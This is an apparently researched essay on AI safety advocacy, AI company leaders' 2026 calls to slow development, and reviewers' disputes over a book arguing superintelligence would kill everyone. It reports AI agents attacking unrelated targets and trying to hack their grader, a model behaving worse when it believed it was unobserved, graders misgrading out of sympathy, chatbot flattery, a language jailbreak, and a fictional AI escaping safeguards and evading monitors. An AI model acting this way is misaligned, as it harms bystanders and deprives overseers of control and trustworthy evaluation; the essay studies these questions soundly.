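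Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public gives more weight to what activists do than to what they say they want, since groups write their mission statements to make a good impression. Part of the explanation may be that participants saw a smaller difference between the moderate and radical demands than between the tactics. In the climate experiment, the radical tactics raised the group's rating for radical methods from 26 to 72, while the radical demands raised its rating for radical aims only from 40 to 66. A demand as startling as bombing a foreign data center might have had more effect. Participants certainly noticed the demands, though, because in the animal rights experiment, calling for an end to all use of animals reduced support for the other group about twice as much as blocking traffic and throwing entrails did.

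Extreme demands may work better when people are judging policies instead of groups. A political scientist who ran six survey experiments on American policy debates found that adding an extreme proposal made the mainstream proposal on the same side look more centrist and increased support for it. Support for a policy is closer to what moderates in AI safety want, since they care more about passing a transparency law than about being liked. If the result carries over, Yudkowsky's demands could help such a law even if they did nothing for the organisations promoting it. However, the experiments did not test AI policy, and an opponent of the law could describe it as the first step towards the ban.

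Both kinds of contrast require people to have heard of the radicals. Of the British adults surveyed after the motorway protests, 92% said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, according to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Social Change Lab thought the flank effect might work best in large movements, where people can easily tell radical groups from moderate ones.

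The radicals' main message may not be the one that moves people to act. In a March 2026 experiment, Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act on each. Human extinction came last, scoring 14 out of 100. Moderates can take this as a reason not to campaign on extinction, but it also supports having several groups with different messages, since a person unmoved by one may respond to another.

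### Whether outsiders can tell the groups apart

Leicht accepts that vocal activists can benefit moderates, as long as people see the moderates as clearly distinct and cannot link them to the radicals. He thinks AI safety is very unlikely to meet this condition if its existing organisations create the movement themselves. He pointed out that MATS, a programme that trains people for careers in AI safety, had also begun preparing people to build a movement. A journalist looking into protest organisers' backgrounds could find the same programme, and perhaps the same donors, behind a moderate think tank.

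The groups also argue on the same forums. LessWrong hosted the comment about vetoes, Yudkowsky's attack on moderates and Shlegeris's defence of them. Regular readers take these arguments as proof that the groups disagree, but someone who visits once may conclude that they are all one group.

How much this matters depends on the audience. Most voters will never investigate a think tank's grants, but they may not know that AI safety has factions. Officials are better able to tell the groups apart, but Leicht says some already judge advice by who funds it. Opponents will emphasise any connection they find, and the man suspected of attacking Altman's home gave them one. Transformer reported that he had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. Simpson and colleagues expected such linking to weaken the benefit to moderates and perhaps reverse it. In their experiments,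 nobody tried to tell participants that the two groups were really one.

Separate funding and clearly different demands would help. Hendrycks probably meets Leicht's condition better than most, since his co-authors and national security arguments give him a reputation of his own. A small policy group whose main donor also pays for protests would find it harder to meet, even if its staff sincerely disagree with the protesters.

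In Social Change Lab's *AI in on the march*, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) found a small movement split between people concerned with present harms and people concerned with extinction, and recommended more coordination. Rogers thinks the climate movement can contain many different groups because they share the goal of limiting warming, and she suggested that AI groups meet regularly to look for a common aim. A Social Change Lab article in Waging Nonviolence (2025) also described resistance to AI as scattered and local. Coordination might make a movement stronger, but opponents could cite every joint meeting as evidence that the moderates and radicals are one organisation. The no-veto approach avoids this problem but leaves the groups without an agreed aim.

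### How distancing can help both sides

If moderates benefit only when people see them as distinct from radicals, saying "we are not like them" can help them get that benefit. The moderate groups in the 2022 experiments never mentioned the radicals, and Simpson and colleagues thought the effect could have been stronger if the moderates had disowned them. A moderate who tells a senator that Yudkowsky is wrong about the odds, and that a testing law would be enough for now, may therefore be benefiting from Yudkowsky's more extreme position.

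Moderates benefit from the contrast with radicals only while the radicals can still be heard. Moderates can state their disagreement and leave the radicals in the debate, but if they persuade donors to drop the radicals or editors to ignore them, they lose the comparison that made them look moderate. Leicht urged funders to disassociate themselves very clearly from movement-building. That would make the expert groups more distinct, but if it also left the movement without money, the contrast would disappear.

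Moderates can also do damage by describing the radicals as unreasonable. The LessWrong post *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect* describes people exploring a cave as stones begin to fall. Some want to go deeper and others to leave at once. A third group then suggests putting on helmets and continuing carefully, which makes leaving look extreme, though it had been one of two ordinary options. When a large rock falls, the explorers agree to wear helmets instead of leaving.

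Critics made this complaint in 2023 about responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise to add safeguards as their models become more capable. They objected that Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme option, and that another organisation had called its version a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. The cave story shows that a moderate proposal can draw support away from a radical one as well as gain from it. But the story assumes that the people who want to leave are right, and if helmets are enough, the third group has helped everyone.

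Staging a disagreement would still be unwise. Simpson and colleagues suggested that moderates might benefit from "strategically deploying" radical groups, but AI advocates who tried this would be deceiving officials about their own views, and anyone who discovered the plan would have proof that the groups were working together. The PauseAI volunteer with a background in machine learning was more honest. The volunteer thought that radicals prepare an audience for moderates, but said this was not a motive for campaigning, since "of course I express my real position". The belief only made the volunteer worry less about doing harm if the moderates turned out to be right.

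## AI company leaders who criticised doomers and later called for a slowdown

The heads of the leading AI companies warn that AI could cause a catastrophe but continue to build it. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but TIME noted that the call for a six-month pause two months earlier had lacked support from the most powerful people in the field. By late 2026 all three wanted AI development to slow down, but not to stop.

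### Amodei on "doomerism"

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, begins with three rules for discussing the dangers of AI, the first of which is to avoid "doomerism". He uses the word for the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and more generally for a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about the risks. He believes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, often through sensational social media accounts, and that they sounded like preachers or science fiction writers and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In his view, this made a backlash inevitable and turned AI risk into a polarised, gridlocked issue, so that by 2026 politicians were thinking mostly about AI's opportunities even though the real danger was much closer.

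Amodei does not name any of these people or show that they caused the backlash. Later in the essay, he also attributes politicians' rejection of even simple safety measures to the trillions of dollars a year that AI companies stand to make.

His other two rules were to acknowledge uncertainty and to intervene "as surgically as possible". He wanted to begin with laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. He thought there was a decent chance that governments would eventually need to do much more, but he wanted stronger evidence of an imminent and specific danger first.

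Amodei rejects the doomers' claim that training will inevitably teach an AI to seek power. He thinks they mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof, and wrongly assume that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models instead absorb many humanlike personalities from the text they learn from. But he accepts what he considers a more moderate version of the argument, which is that AI models already misbehave in ways nobody predicted, and that as they become more capable, some of that misbehaviour could threaten everyone. For example, a model might decide to exterminate people because they eat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and has to eliminate the other players.

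He added that companies cannot rely on testing to catch this. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers altered a model's internal workings to make it believe it was not being evaluated, and it behaved worse. He still thought humanity's odds were good if people acted decisively.

But he called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that if the democracies agreed to stop, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody could enforce an agreement with them. He saw room only for a slight slowdown, in which democracies denied those countries advanced chips and used some of the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.

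### The replies

Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, responded angrily to Amodei's essay. He described its opening as "a tirade full of strawmen" of what seemed to be Yudkowsky and Soares's position, and complained that readers could not check Amodei's claims because Amodei had not said whom he meant. Bensinger also turned the charge of self-fulfilling belief against Amodei, arguing that if the head of a leading AI company announces that the United States and China cannot agree to avoid superintelligence, he makes an agreement less likely.

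Bensinger is right that "doom is inevitable" misdescribes Yudkowsky and Soares, who campaign for a ban because they think it could prevent doom. Amodei describes their technical argument more fairly, since that argument is about what happens once someone builds a very powerful AI, and they are nearly certain about that. But the argument doesn't depend on an AI having one narrow goal, because an AI with a hundred humanlike motives could find power useful for most of them. Amodei's remark about quasi-religious thinking is impossible to assess because he might have had other people in mind.

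Caricature came from both sides. Bensinger apologised for an earlier post in which he had sarcastically mixed his criticisms into a summary of the views of Amodei and people around Open Philanthropy.

Bensinger's larger complaint was that Anthropic seldom raises the alarm. Amodei gave his 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" when someone asked him on stage, and Bensinger thought nobody outside the field would know what the phrase meant. He thought a company could warn the public, prominently and in plain words, that its technology might kill them and still believe it had a chance of solving alignment, so he was not asking Amodei to call the situation hopeless.

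Harlan Stewart, also of MIRI, discussed the essay with Liron Shapira in Shapira's *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*. They objected to its "missing mood" and thought Amodei was shifting the Overton window in the wrong direction. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz also found major problems with the essay, but he thought slightly better of Anthropic after reading it.

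Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with the core message of Amodei's essay, that AI poses massive risks and that humanity may handle them badly. His main criticism, in a passage Bensinger quotes, was that Amodei strongly implied Anthropic "has this covered" on alignment, as though the danger would be modest if Anthropic led with a little time to spare. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20% even if Anthropic had a three-month lead. He expected many of the company's own safety researchers to agree that it did not have the problem covered. He also thought people skimming the essay would miss how many deaths Amodei was talking about.

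Amodei had written that he believed "the only solution is legislation", so he was not claiming that Anthropic could handle the problem alone. But he worried most about the least responsible companies, and wanted laws partly to make them behave more like Anthropic. This does not address Greenblatt's concern that Anthropic's own methods might fail.

### The call to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said that competition discouraged companies and countries from slowing down alone, and that nobody had the tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the US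 government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

The lab employees who signed the open letter were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slower pace now, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Even so, their request addressed Amodei's main objection to a halt, that nobody could enforce one. Much of what inspectors would need to police a slowdown would also help them police a ban. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so it was not a revolt against management.

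Amodei changed his position in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons why companies had to slow the improvement of their models. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

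He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they could check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

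Amodei still thought the pause proposed in the 2023 letter had made little sense. He argued that models were then so weak that studying them for alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could now learn a great deal from existing models, and that an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument about research, but the proposed pause was also meant to give time to write shared safety rules and have outside auditors check them, and Amodei was now asking for something similar.

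In January he had said that stronger action would require stronger evidence, and the incident provided some, so his reversal was not arbitrary. He had also called a slowdown "untenable" because it would be difficult to get authoritarian countries to comply. That problem remained, but by September he thought it was worth trying to solve.

Other executives supported him, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Altman stressed that he was not calling for a halt. He expected progress to remain rapid, but wrote that "it should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). OpenAI also agreed to admit outside evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

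### What Amodei's plan would stop

At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. The law would also make companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and let the government block a model's training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Meanwhile, Anthropic would try a 14-day waiting period of its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that this period could lengthen over time. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by six weeks.

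Amodei again rejected a general pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expected great benefits from it, and believed companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

| Proposal | What stops | For how long | Who enforces it | What restarts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 pause letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | AI companies, or governments if they refuse | The end of the pause, during which experts write safety rules |
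| Amodei's waiting period | Using a much more capable model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days at first | A government agency | The end of the period, which the agency can extend |
| Amodei's power to block models | Training, using or releasing a model that poses an unacceptable risk | No fixed time | The government | Better safety and security |
| Anthropic's experiment | Using a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable | 14 days | Anthropic | The end of the 14 days |
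| MIRI's ban | All large training runs | Indefinitely | Governments, under a treaty and by force if necessary | No set date. Yudkowsky thought making superhuman AI safe might take 30 years or more |

Amodei's plan would let companies keep training more powerful AI unless the government finds a reason to block a particular model, whereas MIRI's ban would stop everyone from doing so. His law would also bind only companies within reach of the American government, while the ban is meant to cover every country. Even the 2023 pause would have interrupted the companies' main work more than his waiting period does, because it would have stopped them from training any stronger model. His plan also falls far short of the indefinite global pause that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US had called for.

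Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time the delays would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave these median estimates, which he considers highly uncertain:

- A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.
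- Anthropic's 14 days would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks, if they applied throughout the period of rapid progress.
- The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thought his model slightly underestimated this.

The training delay gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland welcomed the waiting periods but wanted longer ones, and supported the proposals on risk assessment, testing and evaluators. His main disagreement was about whether the United States could make the risk very small without an international agreement. He thought making it that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wanted a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate with China. If China was determined to race, he would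 resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wanted the driver to stop the car, and had likened Amodei's September plan to slowing down to 50. After seeing the 14-day offer, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85.

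In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Amodei for insisting that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause. But he objected to Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry and hoping that rivals will copy its safety practices. A leading company also gives its rivals a reason to go faster, and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's practices would be "woefully inadequate" even if every company copied them.

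### Whether the warnings are a corporate scheme

Some critics think the companies are insincere. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes three versions of this accusation. In one, executives call AI dangerous to make it sound powerful, and therefore useful to customers. In another, they talk about extinction to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism. In the third and most popular, they want rules that only a few large companies could satisfy.

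Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long written about AI risk, replied that experts outside the companies are just as worried. A 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues covered 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, and more than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Some former employees gave up large sums to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left. Alexander also lists Paul Christiano among those who left, but this example is weaker because Christiano had joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board the month before Alexander's reply.

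Alexander also shows that Amodei's fears are older than his company. In 2013, before he had a job in technology, Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence at length with Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he worried publicly about an arms race between AI developers and hoped to persuade them to cooperate. Finally, Alexander argues that such a plot would be very stupid.

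This is convincing evidence that Amodei did not invent the danger to sell a product. Bensinger's complaint also counts against the marketing theory, since a company that used extinction as advertising would presumably mention it more often. But Amodei could sincerely fear a disaster and still prefer the remedy that suits his business.

Karpf's criticism does not depend on Amodei lying. Karpf, who writes about the politics of technology, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on a plan from the head of the company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei himself wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His later call for binding laws and full liability partly answers Karpf, because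 a company that wanted only to protect itself would have little reason to ask for either.

### Why the executives moved

Radicals can reasonably claim some credit for the change. They had spent more than three years arguing for a slowdown. By late 2025, more than 50,000 people had signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety. The idea of a slowdown was already familiar when executives decided that something had to change, and demands for a complete halt made a slower pace look moderate. Axios observed that company founders and chief scientists were taking up a cause that AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centers had once led.

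The timing suggests that new capabilities and incidents mattered more than the radicals' arguments. The radicals had been making their case since 2023, and Amodei still called a substantial slowdown untenable in January 2026. Eight months later he supported one, citing two recent events. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) also linked the July letter to the security incident at OpenAI. Amodei would probably not have credited people he had just accused of causing a backlash, so his explanation cannot rule out their influence. But if their arguments had been enough to persuade him, he would probably have changed his position sooner.

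## What AI safety researchers disputed in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Amodei dealt with the argument for near-certain extinction in a few paragraphs. Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* examined it in far more detail in late 2025, and many of them already feared AI. Yudkowsky and Soares had written the book for general readers and answered many objections in a long online supplement. Most reviewers accepted that building a superintelligence would be very dangerous, but doubted that it would almost certainly kill everyone. Many also doubted that governments therefore had to stop all work towards it.

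### The argument

The summaries by the forecaster Peter Wildeford and by Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the security publication Lawfare, come to roughly this:

1. Engineers grow AIs and do not design them. To make a language model, they arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive structure and let a fairly simple procedure adjust them as it processes trillions of words. Nobody can read the finished numbers and tell how the system will behave.
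2. Training gives an AI aims that nobody chose. A system trained to succeed comes to act as if it wants things, and these need not be the things its makers had in mind. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, yet people ended up craving ice cream.
3. A superintelligence with such aims would defeat humanity. It could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and find strategies nobody had anticipated.
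4. Nobody could correct the first serious failure. Engineers normally learn from accidents, but this one would leave no survivors.
5. All work that could lead to superintelligence therefore has to stop, everywhere, under a treaty with monitoring of AI chips.

The book's full claim is narrower than its title. Yudkowsky and Soares write that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and present knowledge. They think a wiser and better-prepared civilisation could build a safe one.

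In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the journalist Kelsey Piper found two more premises that the authors rely on but barely defend. One is that nobody will soon be able to build an AI that is superintelligent at answering questions but has no long-term goals. The other is that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs.

### Whether training produces alien aims

Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk magazine, agreed that engineers grow AIs but thought this might weaken the book's argument. She reasoned that the most capable systems absorb human values and ways of thinking because they learn from human writing. She also thought it was easy to understand why a chatbot would flatter people into depending on it, since flattery keeps customers coming back. The book's example of a strange AI was Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot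 that tried to break up a reporter's marriage. Collier replied that jealousy is a familiar human emotion and that companies have since made such outbursts very rare.

Collier also noticed that Yudkowsky had predicted in 2006 that AIs would have alien values, when he expected programmers to write them by hand. If he reached the same conclusion then, it cannot depend much on how engineers now train AIs. She called the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence".

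A MIRI employee who had spent months studying flattery in chatbots replied that nobody really knows why they do it. The leading theory is that people rate flattering answers higher, and that training on these ratings teaches chatbots to flatter. In a 2023 study, however, only two of three kinds of flattery increased during such training, and the models already flattered users a good deal before it began. This makes Collier's explanation less certain, though it does not show that the models' motives are alien.

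Several reviewers objected to the book's comparison with evolution. Kraus pointed out that no engineer was watching evolution and pausing it to run tests and make changes. A reviewer on the Effective Altruism Forum added that evolution selected for having children, not for explicitly caring about having them, whereas AI companies can directly reward the behaviour they want in many different situations. This reviewer put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6% and gave a 70% chance that present methods, applied thoroughly, would be enough to avoid catastrophic misalignment.

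Bensinger answered a similar objection in his reply to the philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. He said the argument does not depend on evolution. In his view, training for success tends to produce a jumble of drives that add up to good behaviour during training, and companies patch whatever goes wrong without understanding the cause. For example, they trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, but in 2024 users could still get round the refusals by asking in Portuguese. Bensinger expects a superintelligence to find many more situations that nobody trained it for.

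Changing Lanes' *Book Review* raised the more basic objection that the book never establishes that a capable AI must want anything. When reposting the review, its author described an Anthropic experiment that seemed to be evidence against this objection. Models grading transcripts gave good grades about 74% of the time when told that a bad grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, but only 3% of the time when told that a good grade would. The models acted as if sparing the transcript's author mattered more than grading accurately. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that AIs acquire aims of their own, but reluctance to see someone punished is a very human aim, as Collier would have expected.

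Piper thought most of the intelligent disagreement was about whether a superintelligence needs long-term goals at all. Many people imagine "a much better version of ChatGPT", which would help cure cancer but never pursue plans of its own. She guessed that current projects would produce AIs that were superintelligent only in some respects. But she admitted that companies were also spending billions of dollars on agents that act independently. Cyberattacks by AI agents alarmed Amodei in 2026.

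### Whether a superintelligence would win

Piper found this the most convincing part of the book. She compared people trying to contain a superintelligence to her five-year-old, who cannot understand how a parent worked out what happened from a pool of superglue on the floor. She also doubted that people would follow even a perfect containment plan, since the United States could not even stop the sale of its best chips to its main rival.

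Kraus replied that "intelligence is not the same as power". The book includes a three-chapter story about an AI named Sable, which gets past its safeguards, steals a copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus thought people could stop it at each step. Companies and laboratories could improve their security, and cheap language models could read everything a more powerful AI writes and look for signs of malice. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents by then, some on humanity's side. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to steer those agents either, so the agents might cooperate and leave humans out. Kraus thought imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent that.

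Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to learn a great deal about biology from existing data and simulations, and to use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. The biologists Collier asked were extremely sceptical that anyone could do such biological engineering without many slow experiments in the real world.

In Transformer's *Book Review*, Shakeel Hashim complained that the authors could not explain why humans keep monkeys around when eliminating them might serve human aims better. Piper drew the opposite lesson from other species, because people have to work quite hard not to wipe them out by accident.

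Piper and Kraus were partly talking about different AIs. Piper had in mind an AI as far above adults as adults are above small children, while Kraus's obstacles matter most against an AI only moderately better than people. Collier thought AIs might outperform human experts across a wide range of abilities before any could take over the world alone. How much the obstacles help therefore depends on how long AIs remain only moderately better than people.

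### Whether there is only one chance

In her review, Collier complained that Yudkowsky and Soares spend only two sentences on "fast takeoff", a rapid jump from below human ability to far above it on most tasks. She thought their claim that humanity gets one shot depends on a fast takeoff. If AI improves gradually, researchers can study the failures of weaker systems and correct them before anyone builds a system that could kill everyone. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, whose title abbreviates the book's, also says that Yudkowsky and Soares still reason as they did when they expected a sudden jump. Piper said the weakest part of their argument was the possibility that a laboratory could stumble into superintelligence overnight.

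Max Harms of MIRI disagreed with Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He pointed out that Sable, the AI in the book's story, cannot improve itself much until after humanity has lost control. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story that way to show that their argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Harms compared superintelligence to an asteroid that people have one chance to deflect. Earlier space missions are useful preparation, but they do not provide a second chance. Similarly, an AI that tries to take over and fails may teach researchers something, but it does not give them experience with one strong enough to succeed.

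Bensinger compared gradual progress to giving a general one new soldier a day. Tests on a general who is too weak for a coup do not reliably show what he will do once he is strong enough. This problem appeared on a small scale in the Anthropic experiment that Amodei described, in which a model behaved worse once researchers made it believe nobody was testing it. But researchers discovered the difference while the model was still harmless, which is how gradualists hope to make progress.

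Collier conceded in her answer to Harms that she had exaggerated when she described the book as relying on the most extreme kind of intelligence explosion. She still thought its story needed a radical break between the first dangerous AI and everything before it. In the story, engineers leave the AI, Sable, to think for sixteen hours overnight, and it works out how to escape. Collier asked why the lessons from earlier models would be useless if Sable's abilities were just stronger versions of theirs.

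One LessWrong user accused Collier of misreading the story. She had said that Sable invents its own non-human way of reasoning, but its engineers had designed it to reason in strings of numbers instead of words. The user also thought Sable's three technical advances were no larger than those separating recent generations of real models. Another user replied that Sable does later develop a new way of thinking that its monitors cannot follow, so Collier's point still held. The video channel AI in Context explained in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that its own retelling made Sable more like a larger version of present models. The channel did not think a dangerous scenario needed major breakthroughs in design.

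Harms conceded in turn that the book does not show that everyone is certain to die, since nobody can know how good alignment research will be when the first superintelligence arrives. Collier said she would have agreed with a book claiming an unacceptably high chance of death. She thought the book's case was "maybe plausible" without a sudden break but could not see how it was certain.

Another participant rejected the idea that there would be one decisive system. The participant argued that if parents used genetic engineering to have ever more capable children, there would be no single day on which someone created "the superhuman". Enhanced people would gradually gain wealth and influence, and society could correct mistakes along the way. AI might take over the same way. Someone replied that a gradual process can still pass a point of no return without anyone noticing. In 2025 people were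 already arguing against a ban because so much of the stock market depended on AI, which had not been true five years earlier.

### Whether weaker AIs could help

Buck Shlegeris once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares and used to make a similar argument. He was sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if someone built a superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. But he thought Yudkowsky and Soares kept switching between this claim and the unqualified one in the title. By the time anyone can build a superintelligence, researchers may have worked with powerful AIs for years, seen them misbehave, and learned to use them for safety research. To defend the title's claim, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that these changes won't make enough difference, and Shlegeris thought they had said almost nothing about this. Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds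 It, Everyone Dies*, thought Shlegeris's main reservation was that he expected the world to change before superintelligence arrived.

MacAskill suggested that people could first align an AI somewhat weaker than themselves, then use it to help align a slightly stronger one, and so on. He does expect AI to speed up its own development. His best guess is that once AIs do all AI research, they will make three to five years of progress in one year, though he gives a 10 to 20% chance of a much larger acceleration.

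Bensinger doubted that the chain would work, because he expected an AI too weak to notice its own misaligned aims to be too weak to solve alignment as well. The book's supplement adds that people cannot tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus thought this was too strong. He found it hard to rule out near-future AIs that produce useful ideas while being aligned enough "to consistently avoid murdering people".

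Bensinger also thought it reckless to rely on smooth progress. Paul Christiano, the best-known advocate of the gradual view, put the chance of an abrupt takeoff at 30% in 2018. According to Bensinger, Christiano said in 2022 that he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, which he later lost.

In the book's story, Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still the most famous open problem in mathematics when Kraus wrote his review. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved it in November 2026. Kraus had thought it implausible that a world with such an AI would have no serious safety testing or regulation and would never suspect an AI of causing a disaster.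 He was largely right, because by November executives were calling for a slowdown and had promised to let in outside evaluators. They had also noticed and survived the agents' cyberattacks, the kind of warning gradualists had hoped for.

But progress has been less steady than Collier's review suggested. She wrote in 2025 that AI had followed fairly predictable trends, and a year later Amodei said progress had sped up drastically because AIs were helping to build their successors. Faster progress leaves less time to learn from each generation of models, even though it is different from a jump within a single training run.

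### How likely the reviewers thought disaster was

The reviewer who arrived at 2.6% did so by multiplying five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have gone badly:

- 90% that someone builds superintelligent agents
- 30% that ordinary training fails to align them
- 30% that better methods fail too
- 40% that people do not shut the project down after a near miss
- 80% that the AI is able to kill or disempower everyone.

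The result is very sensitive to the three middle numbers. If each were 60%, the total would be about 16%. They are also likely to rise together, because if alignment is too hard for ordinary training, it is more likely to be too hard for better methods as well. The reviewer tried to allow for this by making each step conditional on the ones before, but people find such estimates difficult. The reviewer also gave about an 8% chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways.

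These are some of the figures from the debate over the book. The reviewer collected those for Lifland, Carl Shulman and Toby Ord, who have all long studied such risks.

| Person | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | About 98 to 99.5% | Extinction if anyone builds superintelligence under present conditions |
| Mowshowitz | "Probably" | The same |
| Eli Lifland | About 33% | AI catastrophe |
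| Carl Shulman | 20% | AI catastrophe |
| Toby Ord | About 10% | AI catastrophe |
| Will MacAskill | 1 to 10% | AI takeover |
| The Effective Altruism Forum reviewer | 2.6% | Misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone |

Yudkowsky and Soares put humanity's chance of survival at 0.5 to 2%, according to Mowshowitz's *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*. Mowshowitz is less confident, and in his own *Book Review* he inserted a "probably" into their title. The LessWrong post *The title is reasonable* similarly defends the title as probably true, with less certainty than Yudkowsky and Soares.

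The reviewers do not represent AI researchers in general. They chose to write about the book, many of them belong to the same small community, and several are journalists or philosophers. Surveys cover a broader group, but the available figures are older than the book. The Effective Altruism Forum reviewer cited a median estimate of about 5% among AI experts in 2023, while more than half of the researchers in the survey by Grace and colleagues gave at least 10%. The wording of the questions may explain much of the difference. The 2026 estimates come from individuals such as Hubinger and Christiano, who are both deeply worried but whose figures are also far below Yudkowsky and Soares's.

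Reviewers could give a low estimate and still be worried. The one who estimated 2.6% called that number insane and compared the world's situation to riding in a car driven by a ten-year-old. Piper thought the companies' plan to build superintelligence was "ludicrously dangerous" and could not see why a democratic society should allow it. Kraus wrote that even a small chance of extinction was arguably too high. The columnist Matthew Yglesias doubted that superintelligence was imminent but agreed that releasing one, given what is known now, would be profoundly dangerous.

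### Whether a ban follows

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier wrote that mainstream safety organisations considered such policies impossible to carry out and thought they "would tank the global economy". Harms answered that eight chips cost more than $200,000, so few people would notice the limit, and that everyone could keep using existing AI. A participant in the discussion defended Collier, pointing out that more than 10% of the value of large American companies depended on AI, and expected a ban to cause a market crash and perhaps a small recession. These would be serious harms, but anyone who accepted the rest of the book's argument would be willing to bear them.

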